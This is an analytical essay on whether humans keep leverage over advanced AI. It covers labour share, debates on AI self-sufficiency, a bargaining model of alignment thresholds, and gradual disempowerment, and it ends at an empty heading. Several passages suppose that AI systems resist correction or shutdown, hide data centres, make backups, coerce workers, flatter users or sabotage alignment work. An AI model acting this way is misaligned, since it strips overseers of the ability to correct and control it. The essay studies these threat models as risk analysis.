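Autor and Kausik (2026) report in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. They fitted a production function to data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and estimate that a further fall in the labour share would raise the average wage in all twelve. The falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, the labour share rose slightly on average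 between 1995 and 2021.

On these estimates, rich countries were still in the phase where automation raises wages. The estimates assume competitive markets. If firms' market power caused the labour share to fall, it would have lowered wages directly. The data end in 2021 at the latest, so they do not include the effects of AI systems released since then.

The labour share also sets a minimum on how much an economy needs human work. In a competitive economy, when the first workers stop, output falls by roughly their wages. Each further worker who stops reduces output by more, because fewer people are left to cover the essential tasks. If everyone in the United States had stopped working in 2019, output would therefore have fallen by at least 58 per cent, and in practice to nearly zero.

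Automation of physical work has tended to spread slowly even after the technology works. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, Lee recalls visiting a university campus six years earlier to see small wheeled robots deliver lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profit margins. Lee says Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago. Its cars now work, but he expects it will take years more before most taxis are driverless.

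### What machines still need from people

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes a demanding test of how much AI depends on people. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. It would need factories, mines and robots as well as software. At present, AI depends on people for at least the following:

- mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips
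- building and running power plants
- maintaining data centres and networks, including climbing poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables
- building and repairing the robots that might take over the rest

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes about technology, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

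Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects this is mainly because their software isn't good enough, which AI progress could fix. Lee puts more weight on the hardware. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair within days.

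A rough calculation suggests that building enough robots is less of an obstacle than making them dexterous and keeping them in repair. Lee thinks that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human workers. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 20 million after ten years. If those robots were as capable and durable as people, production could come close to Lee's figure in about the time that Cotra expects. But if each robot wore out after a week, even 20 million would not be enough.

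Cotra and Lee also discuss knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Restarting production might take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of technicians know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. The AI would be in much the same position as Franklin's men in the Arctic. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, because chip makers already struggle to meet demand, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the incentive, since a plant might not produce chips much faster without its staff.

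Cotra suggests that very capable AI might replace human workers without humanoid robots, by directing laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the machines could take decades to develop. Nobody has built them, so the possibility makes forecasts of a slow transition less certain but does little to support forecasts of a fast one.

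How independent machines are of human work depends on how long people stay away, because machines need repair. A data centre might run for days without its staff and then fail because it needs a spare part. Threatening to stop work for a day could therefore give people little leverage over an AI system, even if it would not survive a permanent stoppage.

Well before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, it might need human bodies but not human expertise. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra thinks a few thousand such workers might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the awkward jobs are spread across the world, and a mine in Chile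 needs someone there. In either case, production would still depend on people, but almost any able-bodied adult could replace any other because the AI would have the knowledge.

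## How being needed gives a party leverage

If almost any adult could do the work an AI still needed from people, the AI would depend on people but not on any particular person. This complicates premise 3, that a party loses leverage when others no longer need it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, wrote in 2022 that where machines complement human work, people "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". Mohseni's model supports the premise, but it also shows that people can remain indispensable and still have very little bargaining power.

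### What an agreement guarantees

Suppose a shopkeeper pays a gang 200 dollars a month not to burn down his shop. Both sides prefer this arrangement to a burnt shop and nobody gets hurt, but the shopkeeper is worse off than if the gang had never existed. The burnt shop is his disagreement point, meaning what he gets if there is no deal, so he will accept anything better. To know whether the relationship is good for him, we have to compare it with his position before the gang arrived, which Mohseni calls the no-interaction baseline.

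The same gap could arise in bargaining between humans and AI without any threat of violence. If the two sides stopped cooperating, AI systems might still outbid people for land, energy and materials, leaving people with less than they had before AI. People would then have reason to accept an agreement that was better than this but still left them worse off than before AI. Mohseni writes *δ* for the fraction of their earlier welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails. When *δ* is zero, humans' disagreement point equals their baseline, so no voluntary agreement can leave them worse off than before.

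In the model, humans and AI systems are two parties whose behaviour affects each other, and what each gets depends on how it would fare without the other's cooperation. This applies even if they never formally negotiate. The model assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, whether or not they have feelings or intentions.

### When exchange can work

Humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are when humans use them. More resources always raise welfare, but each addition raises it less than the one before. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Mohseni assumes that AI raises *s*, which lets humans reach their old welfare with fewer resources.

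The other quantities are:

- *x_h*, the share that restores humans' earlier welfare (called *h* above), which equals 1/*s* with this welfare function
- *x̄*, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going
- *κ*, the AI's capability, or its output per unit of resources when humans cooperate
- *θ*, the AI's independence from humans
- *γ*, the cost humans can impose on the AI, as a fraction of its full output

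Take an AI that does not care about humans and that humans cannot harm. With all the resources and no human help, it produces *θκ*. If it gives humans a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from this only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so it will never give up more than 1 − *θ*. Humans gain only if they get more than *x_h*, and the AI gets no help at all unless they receive at least *x̄*. An exchange can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other exactly when

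*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*).

If *s* is 4, *x_h* is 0.25, meaning humans need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. If *x̄* is 0.1, exchange can then work only while independence is below 0.75. Raising *s* to 10 lowers *x_h* to 0.1 and raises the limit to 0.9. Raising *s* further makes no difference unless *x̄* also falls, because the AI still has to spend a tenth of the resources to keep people working. Once independence reaches 1, no level of human productivity is enough, because people add nothing to output and whatever they receive is a loss to the AI.

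This condition also limits Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage. People may always be able to add something to what machines produce, but if *θ* is 0.95, they add only a twentieth of full output, and if *s* is 4, they would need a quarter of the resources to keep their old standard of living. An AI that does not care about them would not give them that much of the resources in return for so little extra output.

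### Being needed is not enough

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but humans might still get a bad one. Suppose *s* is 4, *x̄* is 0.1 and independence is only 0.5, so the AI would lose half its output without people. It could give humans up to half the resources and still be better off, and humans need only a quarter. Suppose also that humans would lose half their earlier welfare if bargaining failed.

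Mohseni uses John Nash's standard bargaining formula, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by bargaining power. Bargaining power represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. With equal bargaining power, humans get 26 per cent of the resources and their welfare is 0.65, slightly above the 0.63 they had before AI. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get 10 per cent, the least that keeps them working, and their welfare falls to 0.33, almost half its level before AI. They still agree peacefully, because their welfare would be 0.32 without a deal, and the AI produces 80 per cent more than it could alone.

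Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The exchange condition held in 62 per cent, but humans ended up better off in only 37 per cent if the AI did not care about them. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In a separate example, independence, the AI's bargaining power and the harm humans suffer from disagreement all rise together. Exchange could in principle keep humans at their old level until independence reached about 0.67, but it stops doing so at about 0.34, when the AI would still lose two thirds of its output without humans.

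People could be needed and still have little leverage if they were coerced. Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. People would then tend the machines that rule them, as Butler described.

Competition between AIs would help humans up to a point. If several AIs wanted the same human workforce and only one could have it, they would bid up the human share until the winner gained nothing. In the example, humans could then get half the resources. The human share could not exceed 1 − *θ*, because no AI would offer more than human cooperation is worth to it. If independence (*θ*) rose to 0.95, humans would get at most 5 per cent. AIs that are copies of one model, or are run by the same company, might not compete at all.

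#### Workers who can undercut each other

People also compete with one another. Suppose an AI needs a repair crew and would lose a million dollars without one. Two identical crews are available, and the AI needs only one. If the first asks for 200,000 dollars, the second can ask for 150,000 and get the job. They keep undercutting each other until the winner is no better off than it would be without the job. The AI's million-dollar loss doesn't affect the price, because neither crew can inflict that loss alone.

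A party therefore has leverage only if it controls a chokepoint, meaning something the AI needs and cannot get from anyone else. The crews could create one by forming a union and refusing to work separately. They would also have leverage if the AI needed both at once. Workers' leverage thus depends on how hard they are to replace. A chip technician who knows how to stop a particular machine from failing may be very hard to replace. The unskilled workers in Cotra and Lee's scenario, who follow instructions from an earpiece, would be easy to replace, so a strike by a few of them would achieve nothing.

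Even now, most people may be unable to stop AI systems by withholding their work. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee agree that nobody has properly worked out how many people today's AI systems rely on, but Cotra guesses tens of millions, which is about 1 per cent of humanity or less. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the number could be larger. But if the guess is roughly right, AI systems depend on a small minority of people, and the rest have leverage only if that minority acts on their behalf. Cotra adds that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit everyone it needed.

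Mohseni works out an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. Even if the AI doesn't care about this elite, they stay above their old standard of living until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal when independence is only 0.5. This contrast depends on Mohseni's further assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's values for both, everyone else too would need no care from the AI at 0.5. The undercutting result gives a reason for the first assumption, since people who can replace one another bargain badly, but he picked the numbers that determine the size of the gap.

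A small group that controls a chokepoint, such as the supply of chips, could stop machines from overruling humans and still leave most humans without a say. Governments that restrict access to chips may therefore preserve human leverage over AI, but whoever controls the chips holds that leverage.

### The power to do damage

A party can also have leverage because it can hurt others. If humans can impose a loss *γ* on the AI when bargaining fails, the AI will give up a share of up to 1 − *θ* + *γ* to reach a deal. When the AI no longer needs humans at all (*θ* = 1), that maximum falls to *γ*. If *s* is 10, humans need a tenth of the resources to keep their earlier welfare, so they must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

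Humans may be able to do that at first. If the AI could produce 1,000 units and humans could destroy power stations and data centres worth 200 units, *γ* would be 0.2. If the AI's potential output then grew to 10,000 units and humans could still destroy only 200, *γ* would fall to 0.02, too little to protect them. To keep this kind of leverage, humans would have to increase the amount they could destroy as fast as the AI's potential output grew.

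Threats are a riskier source of leverage than being needed. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but one that only fears them would be better off if they disappeared, so it has a reason to hide its data centres, make backups or disarm people. For this reason, Mohseni does not count a relationship held together by threats alone as mutually beneficial. He still recommends that people preserve their ability to harm an AI's interests, because it is the only leverage they have left once AI no longer depends on them.

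### Lost need as a cause

The exchange condition does not depend on the AI's capability, *κ*. If independence is 0.5, an AI with a capability of 1 produces 0.5 alone and 0.9 when it gives a tenth of the resources to people who work with it. An AI with a capability of 1,000 produces 500 alone and 900 with the same split. Cooperation raises output by the same proportion in both cases, so the AI is willing to give up the same share of the resources.

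People can be secure in a world where their work is still needed and insecure in one where it isn't, even if AI is equally capable in both. In the model, no longer being needed is therefore a cause of human weakness and not just a sign that machines are powerful. An extremely capable AI that depended on humans for half its output could still have good reason to treat them well.

However, the result depends partly on how Mohseni divides up technical progress. Mohseni counts an advance that lets the AI do without chip technicians as a rise in *θ*, and one that doubles what it produces both with and without people as a rise in *κ*. Most real advances probably do some of each. A more capable AI may also bargain better, or harm people more if they refuse to cooperate, and either would reduce people's leverage even if the AI needed them as much as before. So the model shows that no longer being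 needed can be a separate cause of lost leverage, but not that it would be the most important one.

Mohseni assumes without proof that machines become more independent of people as they become more capable. Lee gives a reason to doubt this. He expects firms to keep finding it cheaper to combine specialised robots with a person who does the last 1 to 5 per cent of the job, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. If production stops without that person, the machines' independence stays near zero even though they do nearly all the work. Cotra instead expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate everything as soon as AI can handle it, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If Lee is right, people could keep this source of leverage for decades.

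It may also be hard to tell how much leverage people have at any given time. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most research, many robots are at work, and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. The surest test would be to withdraw those workers long enough to see what failed.

### How much an AI would have to care

An AI that needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them to some degree. In Mohseni's model, the AI maximises a weighted average of its own output and human welfare. The weight on human welfare is the AI's alignment, *α*, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't care about humans at all to 1 if it cares only about them.

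Giving humans the share *x_h* costs the AI *κx_h* of its own output. In return, human welfare rises from zero to *b_H*, the level before AI, which is about 0.63. The AI prefers this to giving humans nothing only if *αb_H* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx_h*. Alignment must therefore be at least

*κx_h* / (*κx_h* + *b_H*).

When *s* is 10, *x_h* is 0.1, and this lower bound is 0.61 if *κ* is 10 and 0.994 if *κ* is 1,000. The bound holds however the two sides bargain. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need more, about 0.73 and 0.996 respectively.

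A figure like 0.61 has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units used for output and welfare. Mohseni relies only on the requirement's trend toward 1 as capability grows. Intuitively, a more capable AI could do more for its own goal with the resources that people use, so it would give up more by sparing people.

But the trend depends on human productivity falling behind. If *κ* is 1,000 and *s* has also risen to 1,000, people need only a thousandth of the resources, and the lower bound is back at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far, while an open-ended goal can absorb any quantity of resources. That is plausible for a goal such as making as much of something as possible, but AI systems may not have such goals.

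Developers could also overestimate how much an AI cares about human welfare if the AI has learned to care about something that only partly tracks it, such as people's reported satisfaction. In the model, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.9 behaves like one with an alignment of 0.82 if the measure it cares about responds half as strongly as real welfare. Mohseni also argues that competition between AIs would make them care less and less unless monitors reliably punished the less caring ones.

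### Whether AI goals can be satisfied

Mohseni's claim that alignment must be nearly perfect depends on a premise he calls insatiable goals. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at their old standard of living. When he ran the model without this premise, no combination of parameters required an alignment of 0.9 or more. Where independence, the AI's bargaining power and the harm conflict would do to humans were all high, the typical requirement fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

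*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI goals will be insatiable. An AI might have many goals, most of them easy to satisfy with the output of one power plant, but if just one can always be satisfied a little better, the AI will still prefer to spend the rest of the universe's resources on it. This is a good argument that an AI with no concern for people would not stop at a point convenient for us. It does not establish Mohseni's stronger premise, because the remaining goal might matter so little to the AI that even a mild concern for human welfare could outweigh it.

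In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It could leave a gap for Earth by giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

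He is right about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. But judging by the same number, very little care might be enough. If people needed only that share of the AI's resources, Mohseni's lower bound with *κ* at 1,000 would be less than one in a million. Capability would have to be more than a million times higher for the bound to reach one half. The AI might have reasons besides sunlight not to spare humanity, such as wanting Earth's metals or worrying that people would build a rival. Still, a little care could make more difference than any increase beyond it.

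Some researchers propose making use of AI goals that are easy to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might cooperate for about 10 cents a day, because it would prefer a small, certain payment to a risky takeover attempt. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from Redwood Research, recommends that developers grant some of an AI's harmless wishes so that it has less reason to work against them. Both proposals suit a period in which an AI's takeover attempt could still fail. Risk aversion would not hold back an AI that was certain to succeed, and the Redwood essay accepts that granting such wishes is not enough once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

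### Would an AI that doesn't need people harm them?

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as people contribute less to the economy, they become less able to resist AI systems but also less of an obstacle to them, which removes a motive for harm. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people would have reason to oppose them.

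People also kill wild animals that pose no threat to them, by clearing forests and putting up buildings. Barnett thinks AI systems would treat humans better than this, for three reasons. Humans can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, which animals cannot. AIs might adopt norms that protect less capable agents, because a newer system could one day overtake any of them. And humans might enhance their abilities, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

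In his exchange with Barnett, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that such norms would last among agents that follow them only out of self-interest. He thinks human norms are stable because almost everyone wants to fit in and will punish violators even when they suffer for it themselves. A population of only sociopaths would have nobody reliable to enforce the rules. Barnett answers that people learned most of their cooperative habits because those habits worked, and that AIs in similar situations should learn them too. But people developed property and contracts while dealing with others of roughly equal ability, so that history is weak evidence of how AIs would treat a party they could easily overpower.

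They also disagree about what negotiation would achieve. Two sides can usually find an agreement they both prefer to war, because war harms both. Byrnes replies that such an agreement can amount to extortion. As AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a war and people would have less to offer, so the terms would get worse for people. In the end, the AIs might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, and people might still prefer this to fighting.

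Barnett doubts that even extortion would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much additional wealth. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this. Extra wealth would make it easier to keep people well off, but Mohseni's model shows that it doesn't guarantee anyone will do so. In the earlier example, cooperation raised output by 80 per cent over what the AI could produce alone, yet people ended up with about half their earlier welfare.

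Mohseni agrees with Barnett about an AI that wants nothing people have, since *δ* is then zero. For people to end up worse off, the AI must want something they use, such as land or energy, and be able to outbid them for it. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether an AI's goals can be fully satisfied. The hunter-gatherer example fits Mohseni's account at least as well as Barnett's. Hunter-gatherers became unimportant to everyone else after farmers had taken most of their land, and the farmers took it because it was useful, not because its inhabitants were a threat.

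Barnett thinks people could secure a comfortable retirement even in less-than-ideal scenarios. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he distinguishes a world where humans receive less than 1 per cent of income but live very well from one where they come to harm. The distinction is fair, since in Mohseni's model 1 per cent of the resources is more than enough to restore humans' previous welfare if *s* is above 100. But people with that share could live well without being dominant, because they could still be unable to prevail over machines with different goals.

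Mohseni examines this with a version of the model in which people value both consumption and the ability to correct the AI, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control. Even an AI with bounded goals then has a reason to resist, because a correction might stop it from achieving them. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will let people keep control only if its alignment is at least *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*), where *c* is the weight people put on control, *ρ* is the probability that they use full control to correct the AI, and *g* is how much of its goal it would otherwise achieve, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *c* is 0.5 and *g* is 1, this minimum is 0.17 when *ρ* is 0.1 and 0.67 when *ρ* is 1. The minimum rises with the chance of correction but not with the AI's capability. An AI might therefore tolerate people who rarely interfere with it but resist them once they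 become good at correcting it.

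## How institutions might stop serving people they do not need

Mohseni's model treats AI as a party that pursues its own goals and bargains with humans over resources. Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without human participation. As AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, these systems could gradually stop doing what people want, even if every step looks reasonable at the time. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term gradual disempowerment for this process.

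### Control and dependence

People have some explicit control over institutions, for example when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's participation, so they have a reason, even without orders, to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

A government that cancels elections still needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff hospitals and serve in the army, so it has reason to run schools and clinics and to avoid provoking a general strike. If machines did all the work, citizens who lost the vote would have much less power to make the government serve them.

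*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, makes the stronger claim that, to the extent civilization serves human interests, it does so mostly because humans are extremely useful to it. If votes, habit and moral concern matter more than that, people would lose less by ceasing to be useful. Nobody has measured how much each factor matters, but the history of oil states, whose governments need little from their citizens, gives some indication.

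### One firm, step by step

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the process with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co. Its employees make the hammers, manage the factory and supply chain, and do the marketing and accounts. Then a technology company releases robots that make hammers far faster than people can, and AI agents that can run the rest of the business.

Suppose a hammer costs 10 dollars to make with human workers and 6 dollars with robots, and a rival with robots sells its hammers for 7 dollars. If the owner of Hammer Co. keeps her staff and matches that price, she loses 3 dollars on every hammer. She may care about her workers, but she can keep paying them only until her savings run out, so she buys the robots.

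The owner replaces the managers next. A human manager takes a day to approve a steel contract, and by then the rival's software has bought the cheapest steel. She lets her AI agents sign small contracts, and later all contracts. She can still overrule the agents but rarely does, because she no longer follows the details and her interventions usually cost money. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes a similar hypothetical company. If human involvement only slowed the business down, its owners and managers would have a strong incentive to withdraw.

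Other firms are also dismissing workers, who were customers too. Suppose households used to buy 80 of every 100 hammers and now buy 20, while automated building firms buy the rest. Hammer Co. then earns more by designing its hammers for robot grippers instead of human hands. It makes this change because human customers have less money to spend, without anyone at the company deciding to ignore them.

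The town council used to collect taxes from hundreds of workers and now depends on the company. If Hammer Co. threatens to move away, the council has more reason to listen to its agents than to the residents. The company can also pay for AI-generated articles and videos that promote automation, and some residents will believe them. By this point no machine has disobeyed anyone, hammers are cheap and the company is profitable.

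### The economy, the state and culture

In the economy, people would lose their wages and then much of their influence as consumers. But if AI systems can't own anything, all the income would go to the humans who own the machines, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out. The economy would then make what those owners want, so it would still serve some people.

For the economy to stop serving humans altogether, the law might have to let AI systems keep what they earn. Or owners might let AI systems decide what to buy and invest in, and those systems might represent the owners badly. *The Silent Consensus* suggests that markets could come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even if AIs earned wages, their pay might fall to what it costs to run them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Human owners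 would then still receive most of the income.

A state depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can resist it openly through strikes and mutinies, or more quietly by emigrating, leaking documents or delaying orders. Once automated firms pay the taxes and machines do the fighting and the paperwork, people lose these ways of resisting, though they may still vote. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario in which elections continue but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend, and within about thirty years nobody understands the decisions well enough to contest them.

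Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people might come to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this view reasonable if the AI is aligned, and compares human decision-making to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions. The comparison supports the claim that people could be better off if AI made those decisions. But a 10-year-old depends on the goodwill of adults, so the comparison also implies that people would no longer be in charge.

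Culture has so far had to keep people alive and working, since a movement that taught its followers to stop eating, for example, would soon die out. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas without human believers, ideas that harm people might last much longer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this but expects consumers to limit such ideas, because they have money and a strong instinct not to die. It also expects people to see that those who fell for harmful content were doing badly, and to copy those who were flourishing. However, people get many of their preferences from the culture around them. If AIs made most of what people read and watch, they would also influence what people wanted next.

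### How one loss leads to another

The economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on people at the same time, so when one of them stops serving people, the others may be failing too. People who discuss one of these losses often count on another system to make up for it. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes a typical exchange, in which each answer is reasonable by itself: if wages disappear, the state will redistribute income; if the state stops responding to citizens, democratic values and institutions will restrain it; and if culture becomes harmful to people, there may be an economic or political solution.

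Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20 per cent chance of failing people. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three happening together would be less than 1 per cent. If they always had the same cause, it would be 20 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but three safeguards may offer little more protection than one if they tend to fail for the same reason.

The three systems can also strengthen one another. People with money can pay for independent journalism, and well-informed voters can protect their incomes. Since people today have a lot of influence in all three, these links alone don't explain why that influence would decline. Automation could start the decline, because it can reduce wages even where politics and culture are working well. People could still use their votes and savings to stop the decline, but they would have to do so before those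 lost their value too.

### Why competitors might drop people

The owner of Hammer Co. could not keep her staff because a rival had replaced his. Competition can have the same effect on a whole economy even if no firm goes bankrupt. Suppose firms that keep human managers own half of all capital and grow by 5 per cent a year, while fully automated firms own the other half and grow by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the firms with human managers would own about 9 per cent of all capital.

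States compete in war as well as in trade. An army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't. A state that supports a large retired population has less to spend on weapons than one that abandons those people. Governments can protect firms from this kind of competition by requiring all of them to keep some human managers, but there is no world government to impose a similar rule on states.

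Competition gives firms a reason to remove people from jobs and decisions, but less reason to get rid of human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes that a person can compete by telling AI systems to make as much money as possible and then never checking on them. Whatever owners spend is no longer available for investment, but if their income were vast, they could live very well on a tiny fraction of it. Competition therefore better explains why most people might lose influence than why everyone would.

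### Rule by a few or by no one

Gradual disempowerment could end with a small group of owners and officials ruling through obedient machines. Humans would still be the dominant species, but most of them would have no say. It could also end with no human in control. Automated companies and ministries would follow a course that nobody had chosen or could change. Humans would then no longer be dominant, even if they lived comfortably.

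We could test whether the owner of Hammer Co. still controlled it by asking what would happen if she ordered it to close for a year. If the machines obeyed and she kept most of her fortune, she would still be in charge. If they ignored the order, or if she lost the company by closing it, her control would be mainly formal. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, similarly collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. The British monarchy is a poor example of power being lost unnoticed, however, because Parliament fought a civil war with Charles I and executed him.

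*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that rule by a few is much more plausible than rule by no one. Owners would not have to seize power, because they could end up with most of it by letting markets and culture take their course. For the owners to lose control too, a few dozen people would have to compete so hard that they all lost it, even though truthful AI systems could warn them. At worst, the owners could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed, then take control of the resources.

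The plan to wait in a bunker assumes that the AIs work personally for the people inside. According to *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, the most capable AIs will probably come from powerful companies and governments, and the process that creates them will shape whose interests they serve. An AI loyal to a ministry might resist a minister who wanted to abolish the ministry, while an AI loyal to the minister personally would obey. But a government full of personally loyal AIs could make its leader a dictator. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* predicts that even if developers aligned AI with its users and makers, people would keep granting it more power until it controlled the future.

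Some rulers might also give up power willingly. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) suggests several motives. Rulers might decide that switching off an AI is wrong, become attached to one, or think that AI would govern better than any human. A dictator might trust an AI successor more than a human one. These motives are believable for individuals, but humans would lose control entirely only if every powerful person either handed power to AI or was defeated by someone who had.

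Shareholders already own companies they know little about. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* notes that these companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests, and expects AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders too. That would make the shareholders rich, but not dominant if they could not change what the companies did.

People might also keep governing themselves even if they no longer dominated all their rivals, as a small country runs its own affairs without controlling the rest of the world. Vladimir Nesov raises this possibility in a comment on GideonF's post.

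### Loyal advisers

People with truthful AI advisers could ask which policies would take away their influence, then vote and invest accordingly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This could help a great deal, since people in the story of Hammer Co. lose influence partly because they don't understand what is happening.

AI could influence a decision without making it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled the loss of human agency. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says that AI could make decisions in place of people, join the groups that make them, or choose which options people see. He considers the last of these the most subtle danger, because people would never learn what the AI had left out.

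*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a way to calculate a person's loss from relying on an adviser. It takes what the person could achieve without an adviser, judged by their original goals, and subtracts what they can expect to achieve by continuing with one. If someone could reach 100 points alone and expects 80 with the adviser, the loss is 20. A benevolent adviser reduces the loss and might turn it into a gain. But as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by ignoring the advice, even if their goals never change. People could therefore do well with a good adviser and still end up badly off if it later served someone else.

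People might also prefer AI advisers that tell them what they want to hear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds more adapting their systems for customers. Many customers choose flattering AIs that give them an advantage over other people and play down the long-term risks. Truthful AIs are available, but most people distrust them or resent their warnings. The minority who listen own a shrinking part of the economy because they are more reluctant to use AI. The paper describes this scenario as more convincing than expected, but still ranks AI that seeks power as a greater worry.

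### Machines that people can switch off

GideonF asks whether people could still lose control permanently if developers knew how to build AIs, even very powerful ones, that shut down when asked. He doesn't assume that developers would build every AI this way. He describes eight ways people could lose control. In one, hospitals, farms and power grids depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would do too much harm. In another, organisations that sometimes overrule their AIs lose out to those that never do. The owner of Hammer Co. might then have a working off switch but be unable to use it without losing out to her competitors.

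Legislators could also give AIs a right not to be switched off, and developers would then build systems that nobody could legally stop. Even without such a law, AIs that happened to get in the way of a shutdown might survive more often than others and become more common over time. GideonF expects these processes to feed into one another. His list shows that an off switch is not a complete solution, but we can't tell from it how likely any of the eight is. One of them involves a power-seeking AI that developers failed to align, which is a different danger from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

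*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection. Gradual disempowerment seems most plausible if AIs stay somewhat misaligned for a long time without seeking power. But that period might not last, because developers would have millions of fast AI researchers working on alignment. If those researchers were good enough, they would fix the misalignment, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover instead. Misalignment without power-seeking could still persist if companies knew how to make AI serve people's interests but earned more by selling something else.

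### Noticing in time

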